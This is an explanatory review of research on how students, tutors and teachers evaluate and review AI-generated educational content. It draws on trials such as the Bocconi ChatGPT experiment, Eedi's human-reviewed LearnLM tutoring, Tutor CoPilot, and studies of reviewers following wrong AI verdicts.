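The table applies the lenses to an invented case, in which a trainee teacher has asked a chatbot for a lesson activity on the Treaty of Versailles.

| Lens | Question | What the trainee might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Is it true? | It dates the treaty to 1918 |
| Completeness | Is there enough detail? | It tells pupils to compare sources but lists none |
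| Task alignment | Does it fit the assignment? | The assignment asks for group work, and this is a worksheet |
| Personalization | Does it suit the audience? | The reading is too hard for 12-year-olds |
| Practicality | Would it work? | It takes two hours, and the lesson lasts 50 minutes |
| Creativity | Is it more than a stock idea? | The class made the same poster last term |
| Bias and fairness | Whom does it leave out? | Every source is French |
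| Ethics and responsibility | Is it right to use it? | Pupils would publish their work under their full names |

Detection rates cover only the first lens, so a student could have a perfect detection rate and still use a suggestion that ruins the lesson. The other lenses are useful even when a chatbot makes no factual errors, because they depend on information the student may have and the chatbot may lack, such as how long the lesson is.

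Lee and Yu found little sign that students who adapted an AI suggestion had thought harder than those who accepted it. On a scale of how well students evaluated information from the AI, those who adapted averaged 1.61 and those who accepted averaged 1.44, but the difference was not significant. Some students also gave good reasons for accepting. How much a student changed the AI's text is therefore a poor basis for a grade. With only 44 students, though, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

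The choice between "accept" and "adapt" also left out "reject", which implied that every suggestion had some value. The lenses describe what these students already did. Lee and Yu did not teach the lenses to one group and compare it with another, so nobody knows whether learning them makes students better judges. There is stronger evidence for making students write down their reasons, which led them to accept fewer flawed suggestions in the writing experiment.

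### The Bocconi trial

*Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment to combine AI access with training in reasoning. The experiment took place at Bocconi University in Milan in November 2025, with 1,053 first-year students of economics, finance and management. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to receive training in causal reasoning, access to ChatGPT, both, or neither.

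The training was a short game with 12 two-choice questions. It taught students to set out a chain of causes and effects, to explain why each link should hold (its mechanism), and to say when the claim would fail (its falsifiability). Students without the training played a version with the same questions but no instruction or feedback.

All the students then wrote up to 180 words of advice on how the university's merchandise shop could get more graduates to know about and use it. Those with ChatGPT had it open in another browser tab, running GPT-4o. Three master's students rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it would raise awareness and use of the shop. The researchers also analysed the reasoning and ideas in each answer.

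| Measure | Effect of training alone | Effect of ChatGPT alone |
|---|---|---|
| Rating (1 to 5) | None, or slightly negative | +0.86 points |
| Explains mechanisms | +0.55 SD | No clear effect |
| Says when the idea would fail | +0.85 SD | No clear effect |
| Coherent logic | +0.15 SD | +0.45 SD |
| Number of ideas | Small gain | More than +0.5 SD |
| Variety of ideas within an answer | About +0.5 SD | Small gain |
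| Difference from other students' ideas | Gain | No clear effect |

ChatGPT raised the average rating about 40 percent above the control group's 2.09. It also brought students' answers closer to those of a marketing professor, the shop's manager and an experienced graduate, whom the researchers had interviewed separately. Students with both ChatGPT and the training were rated about as highly as the ChatGPT group and produced about as wide a variety of ideas as the training group.

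The training changed how students thought but not the ratings their answers received, and the rating criteria largely explain why. Asirvatham and colleagues found that, among otherwise similar answers, those that explained mechanisms or said when an idea would fail got lower ratings, as did those whose main idea was far from what other students proposed. Suppose one student suggests an email campaign, a discount and a stall at reunions. Another suggests hoodies printed with graduation years because graduates like to show which class they belonged to, and adds that this would fail if most buyers are parents. The second answer has more reasoning, but it uses many of its 180 words on a single unusual idea. Raters looking for awareness and use could easily prefer the first.

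ChatGPT's advantage came partly from presentation. When the researchers accounted for the answers' logic, ideas and writing style, its effect on ratings shrank from 0.86 to 0.36 points. They attribute the remaining effect to better content. They could not say whether students had learned that content or only obtained it, because students took no later test without AI.

Bocconi University describes the study as the product of a collaboration with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and four of the twelve authors worked for the company during the project, one as a contractor. The researchers registered their plan before collecting data, which limits how far anyone could choose flattering results afterwards. OpenAI's summary still goes further than the paper. *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) states that students had to "evaluate the responses" and "weren't simply handing over their assignments",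 but Asirvatham and colleagues acknowledge that their design did not trace how students reached their answers.

The trial also did not measure whether students could detect errors. Asking when a claim would fail is close to what a good checker does, so the training might well help students judge AI answers. To test this, researchers would have to give trained and untrained students the same mix of sound and flawed recommendations and compare which ones they rejected. The trial does show that students who had just learned a reasoning skill kept using it when ChatGPT was available, at least within the same session.

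### Changes in behaviour and in learning

Several of these designs changed what students did with AI, but very few have improved results on a later test without it.

| Design | What students did differently | Later results without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before use | Asked for more hints | No data |
| Reminder in each reply | Wrote longer messages; may have lost fewer marks to bad advice | Not tested |
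| Shorter replies | Caught more errors of logic | No clear evidence |
| Constant expressions of doubt | Adopted fewer wrong answers | Mixed effects on learning |
| Correcting wrong solutions | Explained and fixed errors | Deeper understanding, in research on algebra |
| Errors hidden in pupils' own chatbots | Reported more awareness of AI errors | Not tested |
| Trying the problem first | Started from their own answer | Better in a large online experiment; no clear gain in a university course |
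| Brief written advice | Attempted fewer practice questions than students without AI | No gain |
| Training in causal reasoning | Gave more reasons and more varied ideas | Not tested |

The two designs with the best evidence for learning also depend least on the AI being wrong. Having students try a problem first works even when the explanation they then see is correct, and a teacher can hand out a wrong solution however good the class's chatbot is. Neither design has yet been shown to help students catch more errors when they use AI by themselves.

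Other ideas are still only proposals. Bo and colleagues' students wanted the tutor to give a percentage for its confidence in each answer, cite the course materials, and show whether other students had found mistakes. Poudyal's literature-review assignment, which includes commentary on the AI's suggestions, is also untested. A list of lenses is untested too, because no one has yet compared students who have learned it with students who haven't.

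### Effort and resistance

Designs that make students think take time. In Lee and Yu's study, students sent an average of about five messages to the chatbot. Requiring one minute of written justification for each reply would add about five minutes to the task and produce about 150 justifications in a class of 30. If the teacher never reads them, students will soon just write "looks good." The teacher also needs time to prepare any planted errors and discuss them afterwards, so that no student goes home believing one.

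People often prefer tools that take less effort. Friedman and colleagues cite research on taking notes with AI in which participants preferred the most help because it took the least effort, but did better on a test after a moderate amount. In the 2023 database course, some students had to draft their first question to the chatbot and reflect on it before they began. Afterwards they were less tolerant of the chatbot's mistakes than other students (3.9 compared with 4.6 on a seven-point scale) and seemed less willing to use it again. Students who had to solve the problem first did not react this way and, if anything, thought the chatbot would be more helpful for other topics.

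Students can also use a different chatbot. In Bo and colleagues' study, 33 students compared the course tutor with ChatGPT, and most preferred ChatGPT. One wrote that the tutor "seemed like gpt 1 in comparison", although it ran on GPT-4. The researchers had instructed it to withhold direct solutions. A design that works in a supervised lesson may therefore do nothing for homework, where students can easily switch to an ordinary chatbot.

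Some of this resistance is reasonable. A student who already understands brackets and wants to finish a physics problem gains little from justifying each line of algebra, and will come to see it as a chore.

Some students, however, did not want to judge AI output. Many of those in Bo and colleagues' study trusted the tutor because their instructor approved of it, and they asked for guaranteed reliability instead of reminders to check. One wanted an assurance that if the tutor's information led to mistakes in an exam, the blame would fall on the tutor "and not on me".

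## Teachers and tutors who review AI output

A student who wants someone else to guarantee an AI's answers needs a teacher or tutor to review them, an arrangement called teacher-in-the-loop. The reviewer usually knows the subject better than the student and can take responsibility for what the student reads. But an adult's time costs far more than a chatbot's, and adults also accept wrong AI suggestions.

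### How a tutor reviews a draft

Eedi, a British mathematics platform that schools use in lessons, has tested this arrangement twice. Each Eedi question has one right option and three wrong ones that each match a common misconception. In the trials, a wrong answer could open a text chat with a tutor.

In a supervised chat, the platform sends an AI model the question, the student's answer and an explanation of the likely mistake, and the model drafts a short message. Before the student sees anything, a human tutor reads the draft and approves it, edits it or writes a different one. After the student replies, the model drafts the next message and the tutor reviews it. A typical chat in the first trial went through this cycle about eight times.

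In one chat, a student combined the x terms of an expression incorrectly. The model drafted a reply that told the student to check them and asked what 2x − 10x was. The tutor deleted an emoji and sent the rest.

Eedi instructed the model to guide students with questions, without giving the answer or revealing that it was a bot. Students knew from the consent process that tutors might use AI, but the screen looked the same whether a tutor was working alone or supervising the AI, so they could not tell who had written a message or check the AI's messages more carefully than a person's. The tutors were responsible for every message and had to revise each draft until they were happy to send it as their own.

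### The first Eedi trial

The first trial, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025), took place in May and June 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. The AI was LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash adapted for teaching, and the 17 tutors were all qualified teachers. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive pre-written hints after a mistake and 74 to receive tutoring. The platform then randomly assigned each tutoring session to a tutor working alone or one supervising LearnLM.

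LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, and the tutors sent 74.4 percent of them unchanged. Many of their changes to the rest were small, with a median of 59 characters. When the researchers sorted the changes by main purpose, pacing accounted for 44.3 percent, clarity for 33.6 percent and tone for 19.5 percent. Tutors usually changed the pacing so that a student who had found the answer could move on, when LearnLM had drafted another question. One tutor said students often "just got frustrated" and lost interest.

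After the trial, tutors reviewed the edited and rewritten drafts and found five factual errors but no harmful content. One draft included the Chinese word for "triangle". Judging by the tutors' corrections, three others misstated an answer the student had just given. For example, one gave the answer as "Certain" when the student had chosen "Impossible".

The LearnLM Team reports these five errors as 0.1 percent of all drafts, but that figure assumes that the drafts tutors sent unchanged contained no errors. As the paper describes it, the review covered only drafts that tutors had changed, so mistakes they had approved would not have been found. The researchers can't calculate what share of errors the tutors caught without knowing how many they missed. The high approval rate is also ambiguous, because tutors who had stopped reading carefully would approve most drafts too. Researchers could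 settle this by planting known errors among the drafts, as they have done in experiments with students.

The table shows how students did after each kind of help, adjusted for their earlier performance.

| Help after a wrong answer | Right on retrying the same question | Right on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Tutor alone | 91.2% | 60.7% |
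| LearnLM with a tutor's review | 93.0% | 66.2% |

On the next topic, students with supervised LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better than those with a tutor alone. The 95 percent interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, so the data also fit no difference or a small disadvantage. The researchers put the probability that supervised LearnLM was better at 93.6 percent. Eedi was less cautious and wrote in its press release headline that AI tutoring with a human in the loop "outperforms" human-only support. The researchers counted only students who reached the next topic on the same day, so the result provides little evidence about what they remembered a month later.

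One possible explanation, from Eedi's chief impact officer Bibi Groot, is that experienced tutors tended to identify the misconception and fix it as fast as they could, while LearnLM kept asking students to find the mistake themselves. Craig Barton of Eedi reports this explanation in Eedi's *AI in Education #7*. In interviews, some tutors said they had picked up new ways of questioning from LearnLM's drafts.

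### A larger trial without the advantage

The second trial ran from April to July 2026 with 1,179 students at ten UK schools, who practised on Eedi for one lesson of 30 to 35 minutes a week. *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026), from the American education news site The 74, reports the results.

According to Eedi Labs' registered plan, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), each student stayed in one of four groups throughout. After a mistake, the first group received Eedi's standard videos and practice questions, and the second chatted with a human tutor. The other two groups chatted with an AI, and a tutor reviewed every message it wrote. In one of these groups, the AI also had information about the student's past work and misconceptions.

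Students with any kind of tutoring answered similar follow-up questions correctly 56 to 58 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent after the standard help. Results were about the same for AI and human tutors. Giving the AI more details about the student made little difference, perhaps because it already had information on the misconception behind each wrong answer.

Nobody has established why the AI's earlier advantage disappeared. The advantage may have been due to chance, since the first trial's interval included zero. The trials also seem to have measured different things. The 66.2 percent in 2025 was for the first question of a new topic, while the 2026 figures appear to come from what the plan calls a "check-out" question, similar to the one the student got wrong. In 2025, AI and human tutors had also produced similar results on questions about the same topic.

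The human tutors may also have improved. Each tutor in the 2026 trial worked with different groups on different days, so a tutor who learned from the AI's questions one day could use them without the AI the next. That would help the students but shrink the gap between the groups.

Neither AI nor human tutoring raised scores on Star Maths, a broad standardised test that 916 of the students took before and after the trial. Students with AI tutoring scored about the same as those with the standard help. Students with human tutors scored slightly lower, which The 74 attributes to their covering less material in more depth.

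Ten weekly lessons are less than six hours of practice, which is little time to raise a broad test score. Barton describes an earlier two-year trial of the Eedi platform, without the AI tutor, that found no clear effect after six months but an effect of 0.17 standard deviations after twelve. A second trial of the platform found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant, so more time may not be enough to raise scores.

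The 2026 trial could also have missed a small gain. Eedi Labs calculated that the trial had a 99 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two AI groups, but only a 59 percent chance of detecting 0.1. Comparisons with the other two groups were less sensitive because those groups were smaller by design.

Girls with either kind of tutor tended to do slightly better on Star Maths than girls with the standard help. Boys with tutors did worse, especially those with human tutors. The researchers suggest that some boys may see a chat after every mistake as a "signal of failure". These differences are tentative because dividing 916 students by sex and by four kinds of help leaves about 115 in each group on average, and chance differences are common in groups of that size.

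Neither trial can show how much review helped, because tutors reviewed every AI message in both. Comparing supervised AI with a tutor working alone shows the effect of adding AI drafts. To measure the effect of review, researchers would need a group of students who used the same AI without it.

### What constant review costs

Groot told The 74 that having expert tutors monitor the AI is expensive and "not a scalable solution", and figures from the first trial support this. After the trial, the researchers ran a simulation in which six tutors worked while six others played students and opened a new chat every minute.

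| | Tutor alone | Tutor supervising LearnLM |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a chat | 3.9 min | 5.1 min |
| Chats at once | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Chats per hour | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| Cost per chat | £1.00 | £0.86 |

Supervised chats took longer, but tutors could handle more of them at once, so the cost per chat fell by about 14 percent. The AI cost less than half a penny per chat. Nearly all of the remaining 86 pence paid for the tutor, so cheaper models would hardly reduce the total. The simulation was small and informal, and the tutors' pay is an average UK rate for online tuition, but even a large error in either would leave the tutor as the main expense.

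The simulation also suggests that the tutors had to review a new draft about every 11 seconds, based on eight drafts per chat and 41 chats an hour. In that time, a tutor would have to read the student's last reply, recall which of three or four conversations it belonged to, and decide whether the draft was right for that student.

Tutor review is expensive if its only purpose is to catch factual errors. Tutors caught about one error in every 720 drafts, or one in every 90 chats, at a cost of nearly £80 of tutor time per error. The same £80 also paid for all their changes to pacing, clarity and tone, which may have mattered more to the students. With a less accurate model, or one without an answer key, tutors would have more errors to catch, so each one caught would cost less.

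Eedi therefore plans to move from a human in the loop to what Barton calls a "human-on-the-loop". The AI would talk to students directly, and a tutor would step in only when the system flagged a conversation that had gone off track. In September 2026, Eedi began a trial of this kind with more than 15,000 students.

Flagging chats for review should work best for problems that show up in the conversation, such as a rude or frustrated student. If the AI says something false about brackets, the chat may show no sign of a problem, because a student who believes it will carry on politely. Eedi could look for such errors by having tutors read a random sample of unflagged chats. Reading one chat in 50, for example, would take little time and still let tutors estimate how often the AI was wrong, though they would find most errors too late to help the student.

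*Bridging the Gap* is the registered plan for another Eedi trial, in which the AI opens a chat after a student's wrong answer and a human tutor joins if the student asks for one. A summary from J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, describes the comparison as "business-as-usual practice". The trial could therefore show whether the combination of AI chat and human tutor works, but it won't isolate the value of a tutor's review either.

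### AI that advises the tutor

A tutor can also write the messages and ask the AI for advice only when needed. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 783 tutors and 1,013 students in grades 3 to 6 in a school district in the southern United States. The tutors taught mathematics by text chat for a tutoring company, and about half of them, chosen at random, had access to the tool between March and May 2024.

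The tool was visible to tutors but not to students. A tutor who wanted help with a student's mistake clicked a button and saw three suggested replies. The tutor could edit them, ask for new ones, or choose another teaching strategy, such as giving a hint or asking the student to explain.

Each session ended with an "exit ticket", a short test that students had to pass before moving to the next lesson. Students passed in 66 percent of sessions when their tutor had access to Tutor CoPilot and in 62 percent when the tutor did not. For students of the lowest-rated third of tutors, the pass rate rose from 56 to 65 percent. The gain shrank as tutors' ratings rose, which makes sense because better tutors already knew most of what the tool could suggest.

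These figures include sessions in which the tutor had access but never clicked the button. Wang and colleagues estimated a gain of 14 points for sessions in which tutors used the tool. The two estimates imply that tutors used it in about three sessions out of ten. Tutors with access also asked students about 10 percent more often to explain their thinking, and gave generic encouragement, such as "good try", less often.

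The researchers found no significant effect on end-of-year mathematics scores. The trial was poorly suited to finding one because they had randomised tutors, not students, and most students switched between tutors with and without the tool.

The tool is cheap, at about $20 per tutor per year, only because the district was already paying the tutors. It improves existing tutoring, while Eedi hopes to provide tutoring to students who have none.

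An inattentive tutor at Eedi can pass an AI error to the student with one click, whereas a Tutor CoPilot user sends their own message unless they click for a suggestion. Once they do, they can also pass on an error. This risk may be greatest for weaker tutors, who gain the most from good suggestions but are probably the least able to recognise bad ones. Tutors did notice that some suggestions were "too smart" for their students and simplified them, but the trial did not test whether they would notice a wrong suggestion.

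### Teachers who revise AI-made problems

Teachers who prepare lessons with AI have more time to judge its output than tutors do in a live chat. *Should there be a teacher in-the-loop?* (Walkington, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how the seven middle-school teachers rewrote word problems with ChatGPT. The teachers produced 143 problems about things their students liked, such as sports, food or video games, and assigned them to 521 students.

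Teachers wrote an average of almost four prompts per problem. After the first version, a teacher might ask for a different snack, a shorter text or a more realistic price. When ChatGPT turned a problem about a plane into one about a car, the teacher had to ask it to keep the car within the speed limit. Another teacher objected, "You cannot have half a coin." A third noticed that a problem had seventh-graders shopping for curtain rods, and ChatGPT changed the rods to posters.

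Walkington and colleagues distinguish such corrections from changes based on taste. They use the term "epistemic monitoring" for checking an AI's output against knowledge, such as whether the mathematics is valid or the situation realistic, to decide whether to accept it, investigate it further, revise it or reject it. A teacher who objects to half a coin in a problem is doing this. A teacher who swaps Doritos for Cheetos is using knowledge of the class, but usually isn't judging whether the problem is correct.

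The same distinction applies to the Eedi figures. Deleting an emoji and correcting a wrong highest common factor are both edits, but only the second catches an error. The share of drafts that reviewers change is therefore a poor measure of how well they check.

The teachers in this study probably checked more carefully than most. They had two hours of training, which covered bias and readability, and two researchers watched them work and asked for their reasons. Walkington and colleagues also cite research in which teachers struggled to find mistakes in problems that language models had written.

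Students did not necessarily like problems that a teacher had checked. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated them about 2.5 on average for how interesting they were and how well they matched the students' interests. Teachers wrote for a whole class, while many students wanted references to the singer or game they liked. An AI system could provide those if it took each student's interests directly, but a teacher could not realistically check a different worksheet for every student.

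### Reviewers who follow wrong advice

Experience as a tutor does not prevent over-reliance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public to judge whether a tutor's praise was effective. Effective praise had to be specific and sincere and recognise the student's effort, so "good job" alone would fail. Everyone first completed a short training module on these criteria.

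Participants judged some examples alone and others with a verdict from GPT-4. In some rounds, GPT-4 also gave written reasons or highlighted parts of the text. The researchers chose the examples so that GPT-4 was right on 16 of every 20.

| | Tutors | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overall, without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Correct overall, with the AI's verdict | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Wrong on examples the AI misjudged, without AI | 51.6% | 53.6% |
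| Wrong on the same kind of example, with the AI's verdict | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Wrong on the same kind of example, with the verdict and written reasons | 75.0% | 79.7% |

The examples that GPT-4 misjudged were also hard for people, who got about half of them wrong without AI. Seeing GPT-4's wrong verdict made both groups do worse. Written reasons made people more likely to follow the wrong verdict, although developers often add explanations to help users notice mistakes.

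The tutors rejected more of the wrong verdicts than the public did, but also more of the correct ones. Judging by Chen and colleagues' figures, when tutors saw only the verdict, they rejected 34 percent of the wrong verdicts and about 21 percent of the correct ones. These rates are close to those of the students who judged suggestions for their own writing. Both the tutors and the public would have scored higher, at 80 percent, if they had accepted every verdict.

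Good praise is harder to define than correct algebra. The tutors in this experiment were also young, averaging 22, and did no better than the public without AI. The Eedi tutors were qualified teachers checking questions with known answers, so they probably caught a larger share of mathematical errors. But most of their edits concerned pacing, clarity and tone, which have no answer key, and their judgement there may be no more reliable than that of the tutors who judged praise.

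The European Union's AI Act classes several uses of AI in education as high-risk, including deciding who is admitted, evaluating what students have learned, and watching for cheating in tests. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, override them and stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Schools that use the systems must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. A chatbot that only explains brackets would probably fall outside these rules, while one that grades students' work and uses the grades to choose their next lesson would probably fall within them. An amendment has postponed the duties for these uses to December 2, 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors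 that reviewers must catch, so a school could appoint a trained reviewer and still not know how many errors that person misses.

### What review leaves for the learner

If a tutor corrects an AI's answer from x = 14/3 to x = 6 before the pupil sees it, the pupil has no error to find. The pupil may still have something to judge, depending on what the tutor sends. If the tutor sends a finished solution, the pupil only has to trust it. A question such as "What does the 3 multiply?" makes the pupil reason about their own work, even though the AI's answer is no longer in dispute.

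Most Eedi messages were meant to be questions of this kind. In one 2025 session, a student chose the right option, and LearnLM drafted a message asking the student to explain in their own words why it was correct. The tutor replaced the request with an explanation, that after subtracting 3 "we have to multiply the whole expression of p − 3 by 4". The tutor's message was accurate and let the student get on with the lesson. But the student no longer had to explain the rule, and Hills considers being able to explain a rule part of understanding it.

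The LearnLM Team gave that as one example of an edit for pacing, the most common kind, which affected about one draft in nine. A tutor may be right to make such edits, since a fourth question does little for a student who already understands and nothing for one who gives up in frustration. But a student who has just picked the right option may have guessed. Reviewers can therefore protect students from errors but also reduce their share of the thinking, and a count of the errors caught would not show that reduction.

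Some errors might do little harm if they reached the student. When LearnLM's draft misreported a student's answer as "Certain" instead of "Impossible", the student was best placed to object. A false rule about probability would be much more dangerous, because a student still learning the topic might have no way to test it. A tutor with limited time could concentrate on errors that the student may be unable to detect.

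Students can also judge things that the teacher knows less about. After some of the personalised problems, Walkington and colleagues asked students whether anything in the problem was wrong about their interest. A teacher can check the percentages in a problem about a video game, but a student who plays it may be the only one in the room who knows that its coins are never sold in packs of 40. The teachers used the students' comments when writing the next set of problems.

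When students can call a tutor into the chat, as in *Bridging the Gap*, they also have to judge whether the AI's help is good enough. Relying on students' judgement saves the tutor's time, but it requires them to notice when something is wrong, which beginners often fail to do.

A tutor who finds an error can also return it to the pupil as a task instead of correcting it. For example, the tutor could send the answer 14/3 with a note that it may be wrong and ask the pupil to substitute it into 3(x − 2) = 12. Because the tutor would already know the right answer, the pupil could practise checking with little risk of being left with a false belief. Nobody has yet compared this with sending the correction. A trial could randomly assign pupils to unreviewed AI, AI with errors corrected, or AI with errors returned as tasks, then give all three groups the same unassisted test a few weeks later.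 Comparing the first two groups would show whether a tutor's corrections help pupils learn, and comparing the second and third would show whether pupils learn more when they check some of the answers themselves.
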